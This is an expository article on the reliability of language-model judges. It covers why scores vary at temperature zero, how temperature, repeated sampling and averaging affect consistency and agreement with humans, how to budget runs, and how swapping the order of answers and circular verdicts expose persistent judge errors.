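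A model's answers can vary even when the software always takes the most probable word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by Horace He, traces this variation to rounding and to the number of requests that a server handles at once.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a long addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for every word.

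Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. The result did change when the same row of numbers went through the chip in a large batch instead of alone. These tests show that a model's answers don't vary at temperature zero because the many parts of the chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

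Servers process requests from many users together, and the most efficient way to divide up the additions depends on the number of requests. A server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order when it is busy than when it is quiet. An identical batch of requests would give identical results, but a researcher sending one transcript to a shared server can't see or reproduce the batch.

He measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Then 992 said that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The responses diverged further because each new token depended on the ones before it.

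A change like that makes little difference to a biography, but a different word near the start of a judge's reasoning could lead to a different point about the buyer and then to a different score. This can happen in many places when the judge writes a paragraph before each of fourteen scores.

He solved the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations are slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can accept the slowdown and make this change, but a customer of a commercial service depends on the provider to make it.

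Setting the temperature to 0 makes most judges' scores more consistent, and some almost perfectly consistent, but a judge running on shared servers can still give the same conversation different scores.

### Whether steadier scores are better scores

Stable scores make it easier for a researcher who rewords a rubric to tell whether the new wording changed the results. Someone who can run the judge only once per transcript may also prefer its most probable score to a random draw that occasionally gives an unlikely one. But the scores could be more stable and still be just as inaccurate as before.

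Li and colleagues tested this directly on 350 MT-Bench questions with human verdicts and 150 harder questions with reference verdicts from GPT-5.4. They ran each judge ten times at each of six temperatures from 0.01 to 3. The table shows the MT-Bench results when the judge scored each answer separately, the format closest to SOTOPIA's. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the human one, and consistency is the share of consecutive runs that give the same verdict.

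| Judge | Prompt | Agreement at T = 0.01, 1, 3 | Consistency at T = 0.01, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Verdict only | 0.54, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.95, 0.87, 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | With reasoning | 0.54, 0.53, 0.50 | 0.91, 0.82, 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Verdict only | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.98, 0.87, 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | With reasoning | 0.48, 0.48, 0.47 | 0.94, 0.82, 0.63 |

Between T = 0.01 and T = 1, consistency drops by 8 to 12 points, while agreement with humans drops by at most one point. Across the whole experiment, after adjusting for the model, the prompt and the type of judging, Li and colleagues estimate that temperatures of 1.5 and above lower consistency by 10 to 17 points and agreement by only 1 to 3. They also report correlations of about -0.8 to -0.9 between temperature and agreement. Correlations that strong mean that agreement falls steadily as temperature rises,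 but the total drop can still be small.

Asking the judges for reasoning makes them less consistent at every temperature in the table, probably because longer outputs give two runs more chances to diverge. It also produces more outputs that a program can't read. When the Qwen judge compared pairs of answers to the harder questions and gave its reasons, 25% of its outputs were unusable at T = 0.01, 28% at T = 1 and 46% at T = 3. Very high temperatures clearly make the problem worse, but lowering the temperature doesn't solve it if the model has trouble following the prompt.

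Lau's average scores were also about the same at both temperatures, so a model that scores generously at T = 1 still does at T = 0. On one question, both Claude models gave an answer almost no credit for relevance and accuracy, on the grounds that it missed what the user was asking, while most of the other models rated it highly. Changing the temperature doesn't resolve that kind of disagreement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts contradicted each other about as often at T = 0.9 as at T = 0.1.

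Another test looked at whether noise changes a ranking. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) needed a judge to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. The judge scored 30 responses, ten written to be dismissive, ten neutral and ten extremely flattering. It scored each five times at three temperatures on a scale from -10 to 10.

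| Temperature | Average spread of a response's five scores (standard deviation) | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold, but the ranking stayed just as good. This was an easy test, though. In a larger set of responses from the same study, the dismissive ones averaged -9.2 and the neutral ones 6.0, so a one-point error would rarely place a dismissive response above a neutral one. Two buyers who paid $85 and $86 would be much harder to rank correctly. The test was also easier because the correlations use the average of the five scores, which removes some of the noise.

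For close cases like those, temperature 0 may be the worse choice. Suppose one agent produces 450 transcripts like A and another produces 450 like B. With one run per transcript at T = 1, their average scores are about 7.3 and 6.7, and the judge's randomness typically shifts each average by only 0.03. At T = 0, each transcript's score is stable, but both agents average exactly 7, so the comparison misses the difference between them.

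This example assumes that the judge's probabilities reflect quality. If A has a higher chance of an 8 only because the buyer is polite, the gap at T = 1 is an error that T = 0 happens to hide. Real sets of transcripts are also more varied, and some pairs will fall on either side of a boundary between scores and look further apart at T = 0 than they should. Whether these effects cancel out depends on the transcripts.

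An unstable verdict can be useful. *Safer or Luckier?* suggests that a changed vote may show that the judge only slightly favors one option over the other, in which case the change may not be a fault. A judge that gives a 7 in one run and an 8 in the next does not strongly favor either score. A single run at T = 0 can't show this, because it gives a 7 whether the probability of that score was 0.51 or 0.99.

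The first premise is therefore true only if everything else is equal. Lowering the temperature makes the model's judgments more repeatable, but on this evidence it barely improves agreement with humans, and it can erase small differences.

### Judges without a temperature setting

Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model's page on Amazon's cloud service. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, lists temperature among the settings that Opus 4.7 no longer supports, along with top_p and top_k, which limit the draw to the most probable words. Tamba reports that Opus 4.8 no longer supports temperature either. Anthropic took a smaller step in August 2025, when it told users in its *Release Notes* to specify temperature or top_p but not both.

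Old code that sets a temperature may fail or run as usual, depending on how it reaches the model. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's blog post, warns that Anthropic's own interface returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. It adds that, according to Anthropic, a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. OpenRouter's guide says that the setting will be ignored, so a researcher who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter still gets scores and may unknowingly report a setting that had no effect.

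Opus 4.7 also gives evaluators less control over how long it reasons. On earlier models, they could set a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. AWS notes that Opus 4.7 rejects such a budget and supports only an adaptive mode, in which the amount of reasoning varies with the request. Evaluators can still choose an effort level, but this controls the amount of reasoning more loosely. They also need to check that the setting reaches the model. OpenRouter ignored one of the two effort settings for recent Claude models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing it on, so the same code could have run the judge at one effort level in May and another in July.

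An evaluator can still fix the exact model version, the effort level, the wording of the rubric, the output format and the number of runs. Several of these may matter more than temperature did. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the type of judging and the choice of model each influenced agreement with the reference verdicts about three times as much as temperature did. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

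Without a temperature setting, the evaluator also has to measure the noise rather than assume it is small, by having the judge score at least some transcripts several times. Researchers who need exact repeatability can run an open model on their own machines, where they can set the temperature to 0 and fix the order of the additions.

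## What repeated sampling can and cannot fix

Having a judge score the same transcript several times shows how noisy the judge is and lets a researcher combine the scores into one. With enough runs, averaging distinguishes two transcripts that both got a 7 at temperature 0 but average 7.3 and 6.7 at temperature 1.

With one run each, the scores often don't show that gap of 0.6, because a single score has a standard deviation of 0.64. A scores higher 56% of the time, the two tie 33% of the time, and B scores higher 11% of the time. With ten runs each, the standard error of an average, which is its typical distance from the long-run value, falls to 0.64/√10 = 0.20. A then has the higher average about 97% of the time.

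### What an average leaves in place

Of the four parts of a score, only the noise changes from run to run, so the average of n runs is:

average = true quality + leaning + transcript error + (noise of run 1 + … + noise of run n) / n

If the noise is independent from run to run and has variance σ², the variance of the last term is σ²/n. The expected squared error of the average is:

(leaning + transcript error)² + σ²/n

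Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in the judge's scores but not the gap between its long-run average and the human score. For example, a human scored a failed purchase 2 for goal completion, while the judge scored it 7, 6 and 5. If the judge's long-run average is 6 and its noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 17 for one run and 16.1 for the average of ten, and it stays above 16 however many runs are averaged.

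The noise also has to be independent between runs. If a service returns a stored response, or the judge gives the same output every time at temperature 0, ten runs contain no more information than one.

### How quickly reliability grows

The reliability of a single run, R, is the intraclass correlation:

R = variance between transcripts / (variance between transcripts + noise variance)

Averaging n runs divides the noise variance by n. Putting that into the formula and simplifying gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

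reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

If R is 0.6, two runs give 0.75, five give 3/3.4 = 0.88, ten give 0.94 and twenty give 0.97, so most of the gain comes from the first few runs.

For example, *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. Both figures come from the same ratings, and the second follows from the first by the formula, so they don't test the formula independently. With only 20 solutions, the 95% interval for the single-run figure is wide, from 0.59 to 0.87.

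The formula can also be turned around to find how many runs a target requires:

n = target × (1 − R) / (R × (1 − target))

The number of runs a judge needs can differ greatly between the qualities it scores. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same research reports five times each. For reports by GPT-5.4, single-run reliability was 0.702 on how well the citations supported the text, but only 0.153 on the reports' general quality. To reach 0.8, the judge would need two runs for citations and 23 for general quality.

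The figure is probably low because the reports were similar in quality, not because the judge was erratic, since the general quality scores varied a little less, relative to their average, than the citation scores. The same could easily happen with the SOTOPIA dimensions for secrets and social rules. Many more runs would then raise the reliability figure, but we would learn little about the agents.

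### Mean, median, vote or weighted score

G-Eval, an early method that relied on repeated sampling, used GPT-4 to rate generated text in 2023. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), it set the temperature to 1, drew 20 scores and weighted each score by its probability. Users couldn't see GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from the 20 samples. If nine of the 20 were 7s, the estimated probability of a 7 was 0.45. The weighted score is therefore exactly the mean of the 20 samples.

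When a model does reveal its probabilities, a researcher can calculate the weighted score from a single run. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares this with other ways of turning the probabilities into a score. The study used pairs of answers in which human labels identified the better one. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and a tie counted as half right. The table shows the results when the judge wrote no reasoning, beside the score each method would give transcripts A and B.

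| Method | A | B | GPT-4o: RewardBench | GPT-4o: MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B: RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 7 | 7 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Mean, rounded | 7 | 7 | 85.2% | 80.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 7.3 | 6.7 | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

A majority vote over many runs ends up at the most probable score, so it would give A and B a 7 each, just as temperature 0 does. The mean is the only method in the table that gives them different scores, and it is the most accurate in all four columns. Across all the models and formats Wang and colleagues tried, the mean beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases.

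Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. Getting 0.72 instead of 0.5 on those pairs adds 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4-point gain. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points Llama gained. Rounding the mean to a whole number restores many of the ties and removes much of the advantage.

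*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested small judge models on summaries, dialogues and other texts. The probability-weighted score usually tracked human ratings better than the most probable score. The paper also compared five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100. Each range was the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset, so no single range is always best.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined scores from reworded versions of a prompt instead of repeating the same prompt. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversations, the average score had a correlation of 0.55 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for the most common score. The gap was similar on the two other datasets. The paper recommends a third method, which accepts a score only if more than half of the versions agree on it. This method's correlation was 0.62 on Topical-Chat, but it leaves out every item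 without a majority, and those are probably the hard ones. Using the average to fill in the missing scores lowered the correlation to 0.51. The plain average did better than this combined method on two of the three datasets.

A single misread score can distort the mean. If a judge gives 7, 7, 8 and 7, and a program misreads the fifth score as 0, the mean is 5.8 but the median is still 7. Checking for unreadable outputs is a better remedy than switching to the median, but the median is safer when nobody checks.

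Calculating the weighted score from a single run also works less well when the judge writes its reasoning first, as the SOTOPIA judge does, because that reasoning largely determines the score. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, written reasoning cut the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A judge might give a 6 in the 40% of runs where its reasoning opens with the buyer's missed target, and an 8 in the rest. The mean over many complete runs would be 7.2, but the score probabilities at the end of any one run would fall almost entirely on either 6 or 8. The researcher has to repeat the whole judgment to capture the variation in the reasoning.

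### When voting makes things worse

For yes-or-no verdicts, taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely. If the judge is right about a transcript in 70% of its runs, a majority vote of three runs is right 78% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of its runs, a vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15% of the time. So voting helps on transcripts the judge usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Accuracy over a whole test improves if the judge usually gets enough of the transcripts right.

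Majority voting is a particularly bad choice for rare failures that are hard to spot. Suppose an agent lets a secret slip in a casual remark, and the judge flags the leak in 30% of its runs. In five runs, at least one flags the leak 83% of the time, but a majority does so only 16% of the time. A researcher looking for leaks would do better to have a human check every transcript that any run flags. This means some extra reading, because if a single run wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, five runs together will wrongly flag about 10% of them.

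These figures assume that each run has an independent chance of detecting the leak. If the judge never detects it, more runs won't help.

### How much judges vary

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested how consistent judges are with sampling switched on by having three open models judge the same items three times with the same prompt and settings. In one task, SummaC, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article. In another, made up of 761 MT-Bench comparisons, they read two chatbots' two-turn conversations and picked the better one or declared a tie. In the table, self-agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and accuracy is measured against human labels on SummaC.

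| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. A majority vote raised accuracy on SummaC by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge consistent but less accurate. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is thin, and weaker than the evidence for the gain from voting, because accuracy without sampling was only 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of an average sampled run, and single runs of the same judge differed by about as much.

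They also tried up to ten runs and found that self-agreement didn't improve. This is expected because alpha describes how well single runs agree. Extra runs make the estimate of that agreement more precise and the combined score more reliable.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty asked three small models to pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions. They repeated each judgment 100 times, changing only the random seed. The questions came from three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the answers came at the end of a two-turn dialogue, McDonald's omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 at temperatures above 0. It didn't rise or fall steadily with temperature, probably because each figure comes from only eight questions, one from each MT-Bench category.

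Those omegas are a poor guide to how many runs a researcher needs, because omega measures the reliability of all 100 judgments combined. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a combined reliability of 0.6 would mean a single-run reliability of about 0.015, so a judge's choices would be almost pure chance. That is hard to believe, because the three models typically agreed 43% of the time on another benchmark, and random choices among five answers would agree about 20% of the time. Omega is also designed for numerical scores, while these judges chose among the letters A to E, which have no natural order. The study does show that small judges from 2024 often gave different answers when a question was repeated.

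Newer judges tend to be much steadier. Norman and colleagues report alphas between 0.89 and 0.99 for current models on MT-Bench, although they ran their judges at temperature 0, so the improvement over *Rating Roulette* isn't all due to the models. There is similar evidence from judges that had some freedom to vary:

- In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), three runs on 30 questions gave a kappa of 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, which has no temperature setting.
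- In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on 6 of 100 records of an agent's work over three runs, and Gemini 3 Flash on 4.
- In *ListQA* (2026), an open OpenAI model scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time.

Most of these tests asked about facts or completed tasks, which are easier to judge than whether two friends parted on good terms.

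Repeated sampling helps less with more consistent judges, because they have less noise to remove and their remaining errors are mostly ones that averaging can't fix. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored responses three times at temperature 0, with a single-run reliability of 0.977. Averaging the three runs would raise that to 0.992. But Haiku's agreement with a second judge was only 0.627, and more runs of Haiku would not reduce that disagreement.

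### Judging again or holding the conversation again

Most studies of social agents want an average over many conversations, not the score of a particular one. The noise in that average has three sources. Some scenarios are harder than others, the same agents can have a good or a bad conversation in the same scenario, and the judge can score the same conversation differently. For S scenarios, K conversations in each and J judgments of each conversation, the variance of the average is:

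V(scenario)/S + V(conversation)/(S × K) + V(judge)/(S × K × J)

Repeating the judgment reduces only the last term. Repeating the conversation reduces the last two terms, because each new conversation also gets a new judgment. Suppose the three variances are 1, 3 and 0.4, and there are 90 scenarios.

| Conversations per scenario | Judgments per conversation | Total conversations | Total judgments | Variance of the average |
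|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 450 | 450 | 0.0187 |
| 5 | 5 | 450 | 2,250 | 0.0180 |
| 10 | 1 | 900 | 900 | 0.0149 |

Judging every conversation five times instead of once lowers the variance by only about 4%, and no number of judgments could bring it below 0.0178. Doubling the number of conversations lowers it by 20%. New scenarios, when available, help even more. Holding one conversation in each of 450 scenarios would give a variance of 0.0098 with no more conversations than in the first row.

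If two agents face the same scenarios, differences in scenario difficulty largely cancel out. The variance of the difference between the agents' averages would be 0.0151 with five conversations and one judgment, 0.0137 with five conversations and five judgments, and 0.0076 with ten conversations and one judgment. The advantage of repeating the conversation rather than the judgment is therefore even larger when the agents share scenarios.

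The variances in this example are invented, but Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, measured all three for voice agents that handle calls to an airline, a personnel department or an IT help desk. A simulated caller with a goal and a personality phones the agent. The researchers ran 213 scenarios five times each with four agents and had the judge score every conversation three times. The table shows each source's lowest and highest share of the variance.

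| What the judge scored | Scenario | Conversation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Progress of the conversation | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Faithfulness to instructions and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Accuracy of the spoken audio | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |
| Correct transcription of names, dates and codes | 20–26% | 68–72% | 6–8% |

The conversation was the largest source of variation in 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and measure. The exception was faithfulness for one agent, where the scenario accounted for 41.9% and the conversation for 40.4%. The judge's noise accounted for between 5.5% and 37.5%. It was highest for conciseness and progress, which depend more on opinion, and lowest for transcription, where the judge compares two texts. The noise with a rubric like SOTOPIA's is probably closer to the top of that range than the bottom.

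Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the variation between conversations to the agents. Some of it must come from the simulated caller, which is also a language model and doesn't say the same thing each time. They limited the caller's variation by giving it a detailed decision tree and rerunning conversations in which it strayed from its instructions. In SOTOPIA, both characters are free to improvise, so an agent's score probably depends more on how its partner happens to behave.

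Work on other tasks suggests the same. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent through its whole test five times and traced 60.5% of the variation in the overall score to whether the finished work passed formal checks. On 16 of 32 test points, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found more variation between a model's responses than between judgments of them, and recommends collecting more responses instead of judging the same ones again. However, it used three judge models together, which leaves less judge noise than a single judge would.

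The Spearman-Brown formula also applies to repeated conversations. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to work out how many times an agent must attempt each task for its average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Voice agents' average scores were fairly stable after a few conversations per scenario. Bogavelli and colleagues estimated that the 95% interval for an agent's task completion rate was typically 0.085 wide with one conversation per scenario and 0.034 wide with three. The second figure is somewhat too low because they calculated it by repeatedly choosing three of the same five conversations. Three new conversations would give a width closer to 0.05, which is about 0.085 divided by √3. The agents' main scores differed by 0.1 to 0.6, so three conversations were still enough for many comparisons.

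### How many runs are worth paying for

Whether a second judgment is worth its price depends on what else the money could buy. Let c be the cost of a conversation divided by the cost of a judgment. A conversation with J judgments then costs c + J, so a fixed budget pays for a number of conversations proportional to 1/(c + J). The part of the variance that depends on this choice is proportional to:

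(V(conversation) + V(judge)/J) × (c + J)

Comparing J with J + 1 shows that one more judgment per conversation is worthwhile only if:

c > J × (J + 1) × V(conversation)/V(judge)

With a variance of 3 between conversations and 0.4 between repeated judgments of the same conversation, a second judgment is worthwhile if a conversation costs more than 15 times as much as a judgment, and a third if it costs more than 45 times as much. The threshold for a second judgment is only 2.3 times for the voice agent with the noisiest conciseness scores, and can be as high as 25 times for transcription.

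A SOTOPIA episode can take 20 turns, and the model has to process the conversation so far on each one, so an episode may well cost several times as much as a judgment by the same model. The judgment could cost more than the episode if the agents are cheap models and the judge is an expensive one. If one of the participants is a human, the conversation costs far more than any judgment, so it makes sense to judge it several times. It also makes sense to do this for recorded conversations that nobody can repeat.

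When the score of a single transcript matters, for example when someone must decide whether an agent behaved acceptably in one episode, adding more conversations doesn't help. The number of judgments needed for that transcript is the noise variance divided by the square of the acceptable standard error. For transcript A, whose noise variance is 0.41, a standard error of 0.2 takes about ten judgments and a standard error of 0.1 takes 41.

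A large set of transcripts needs fewer repeats, because much of the noise averages out across them. In *ListQA*, 10% to 14% of individual scores changed at least once in five runs, but no model's average over 9,045 answers moved by more than 0.0017. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, had GPT-4o mini judge samples of 200 items ten times. The 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the differences between neighbouring models in its ranking. *MÖVE* recommends treating the ranking as broad tiers.

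Beyond a certain point, extra runs mainly make a wrong score look precise. Suppose a judge scores a transcript one point too high on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who knows this standard deviation but not the one-point error calculates a 95% interval around the average score. Extra runs narrow the interval, but the average stays about one point too high.

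| Runs | 95% interval | Chance that it contains the true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average ± 1.96 | 83% |
| 4 | average ± 0.98 | 48% |
| 16 | average ± 0.49 | 2% |

The average gets slightly more accurate, with its typical error falling from 1.41 points to 1.03, but the interval shrinks much faster and soon excludes the right answer almost every time. A sensible stopping point is when the standard error is small compared with the lasting error, which the researcher can estimate only with human ratings or another outside check. In this example, four runs reduce the typical error to 1.12 points, and the next twelve reduce it by less than another tenth of a point.

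The same thing can happen to the average score on a whole benchmark, and adding more conversations doesn't help there either. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five judge models scored ten-turn mental-health support sessions with simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 5. For GPT-5.2 as the supporter, the paper's estimates imply that running one session in each of 50 scenarios leaves a random variance of 0.0055 in the average score. Running five sessions in each would lower it to 0.0014. The variance from the choice of judge was 0.132 in both cases, equivalent to a typical shift of 0.36 points. Averaging over different judge models can reduce this variance, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

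## Contradictions between one verdict and another

A researcher can find some of a judge's persistent errors without human ratings by asking about the same transcripts in different ways and looking for verdicts that can't both be right. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal these errors, since the judge may give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose a judge compares buyers who all wanted the antique chair for $80. It can contradict itself in at least three ways:

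- Order: one buyer pays $83 and leaves the seller annoyed, and another pays $86 and parts on good terms. The judge picks whichever conversation comes first, so the winner changes when the two transcripts swap places.
- Circle: buyer A pays $88 and makes a friend of the seller, B pays $84 and parts politely, and C pays $80 and offends the seller. The judge ignores small price differences, so A beats B and B beats C on friendliness. Between A and C the price gap is large enough to matter, and C beats A.
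- Score against comparison: a warm conversation that ends at $86 gets an 8 for goal completion when the judge reads it alone, and a curt one that ends at $83 gets a 7. Side by side, the prices stand out and the judge picks the curt one.

None of this requires any randomness. In the circle, each verdict even looks sensible by itself, but together they leave no best buyer.

### Swapping the order

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position in both orders, and so picked a different summary each time, on as few as 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on as many as 53%. Choosing at random would give 50%. If the judge may also answer "equal", it can pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other, which is a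 milder contradiction than a reversal. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat ties the same way.

In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges used six qualities to compare chatbot answers that contained advertisements. On average, 31% of their verdicts failed the swap test, and even the best judge failed it 24% of the time.

The preferred position depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries whose order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash split 68 to 38. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second position, by 273 to 27, although Yagubyan found that it favoured the first. One of the two answers in Yagubyan's test came from GPT-4o-mini itself, which may have affected the result. A correction for position bias developed on one task may not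 work on another.

Order effects also seem partly predictable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a judge model's internal activations as it read a pair in one order. The classifier predicted whether the verdict would change in the other order better than methods that didn't use the model's internals. This suggests that many changes come from the pair and the judge rather than from random variation between runs, though the classifier might also succeed by recognizing near-ties.

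Researchers often deal with a judge's preference for one position by shuffling the order of the replies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each pair of replies 50 times in random order. Averaging the results largely cancels the preference but doesn't show how strong it was.

### Steady but incoherent

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and SAGE computes two measures from them:

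- intra-pair instability = pairs whose two verdicts don't match / 15
- total order violation = the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change before all of them fit one ranking, with ties allowed

In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
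|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.76 | 6.36 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Graduate students | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The best of the 13 judges contradicted itself on a quarter of the hard pairs. The students did no better than the best models, but different students judged the two orders, so their figures include disagreements between people. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

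The second measure adds little to the first. Two clashing verdicts can't both fit a ranking, so every unstable pair requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, unstable pairs account for 0.250 × 15 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes on the hard set and 1.08 of the 1.09 on the easy set. SAGE therefore finds few circles beyond the order contradictions, although it may miss some because it settles each unstable pair in whichever direction fits a ranking best.

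*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circles in 4.7% of tests on long answers for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Coin tosses would produce a circle in 25% of cases, since two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are circular. Voting theorists have studied such circles since Condorcet in 1785. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are common when the options are nearly equal.

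Temperature made almost no difference to SAGE's results. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, instability on the hard set stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for Qwen3-4B and between 0.405 and 0.415 for the larger Qwen3-30B. This suggests that random word choice didn't cause most of the contradictions, since there should then have been fewer at 0.1, where word choice is least random.

The individual verdicts were steady across runs, as was the overall rate of contradiction. When 800 comparisons were repeated 20 times each, an estimated 97% or more of verdicts matched the judge's usual one. If that also holds for the hard set, noise can explain contradictions on at most about 6% of pairs (3% for each order), but Qwen3-4B contradicted itself on 38%. Most of its contradictions therefore came from repeating the same two incompatible verdicts, and more runs would not resolve them.

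The researchers attribute these contradictions to "situational preference", meaning that the judge changes its criteria from pair to pair, as in the circle of three buyers. To test this, they had the judge write down its criteria once per question and use them for every pair. This reduced instability by 16.1% and total order violations by 11.0%. A 16.1% reduction would lower an instability of 0.38 to about 0.32, so shifting criteria explain some of the contradictions, but most remain.

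On the hard set, asking for an explanation before each verdict lowered Qwen3-30B's instability from 0.65 to 0.41 but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.35 to 0.47.

### Coarse scores and ambiguous ties

SAGE also measured how often the answer a judge scored higher was the one it chose in a direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat did best, at 78% on easy pairs and 42% on hard ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 69% and 33%. Choosing winners at random would give 50% if no scores were tied, so ties are probably a large part of why the figures for hard pairs are so low.

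*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a coarse scale can make a judge's single scores conflict with its direct comparisons. For example, a buyer who paid $83 and one who paid $85 may both get a 4 out of 5, though the judge prefers the first when it compares them directly. The study counts this as a conflict. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4's single scores and comparisons matched very well, but this may be compatible with the *TrustJudge* explanation, since they also noted that single scores gave more ties.

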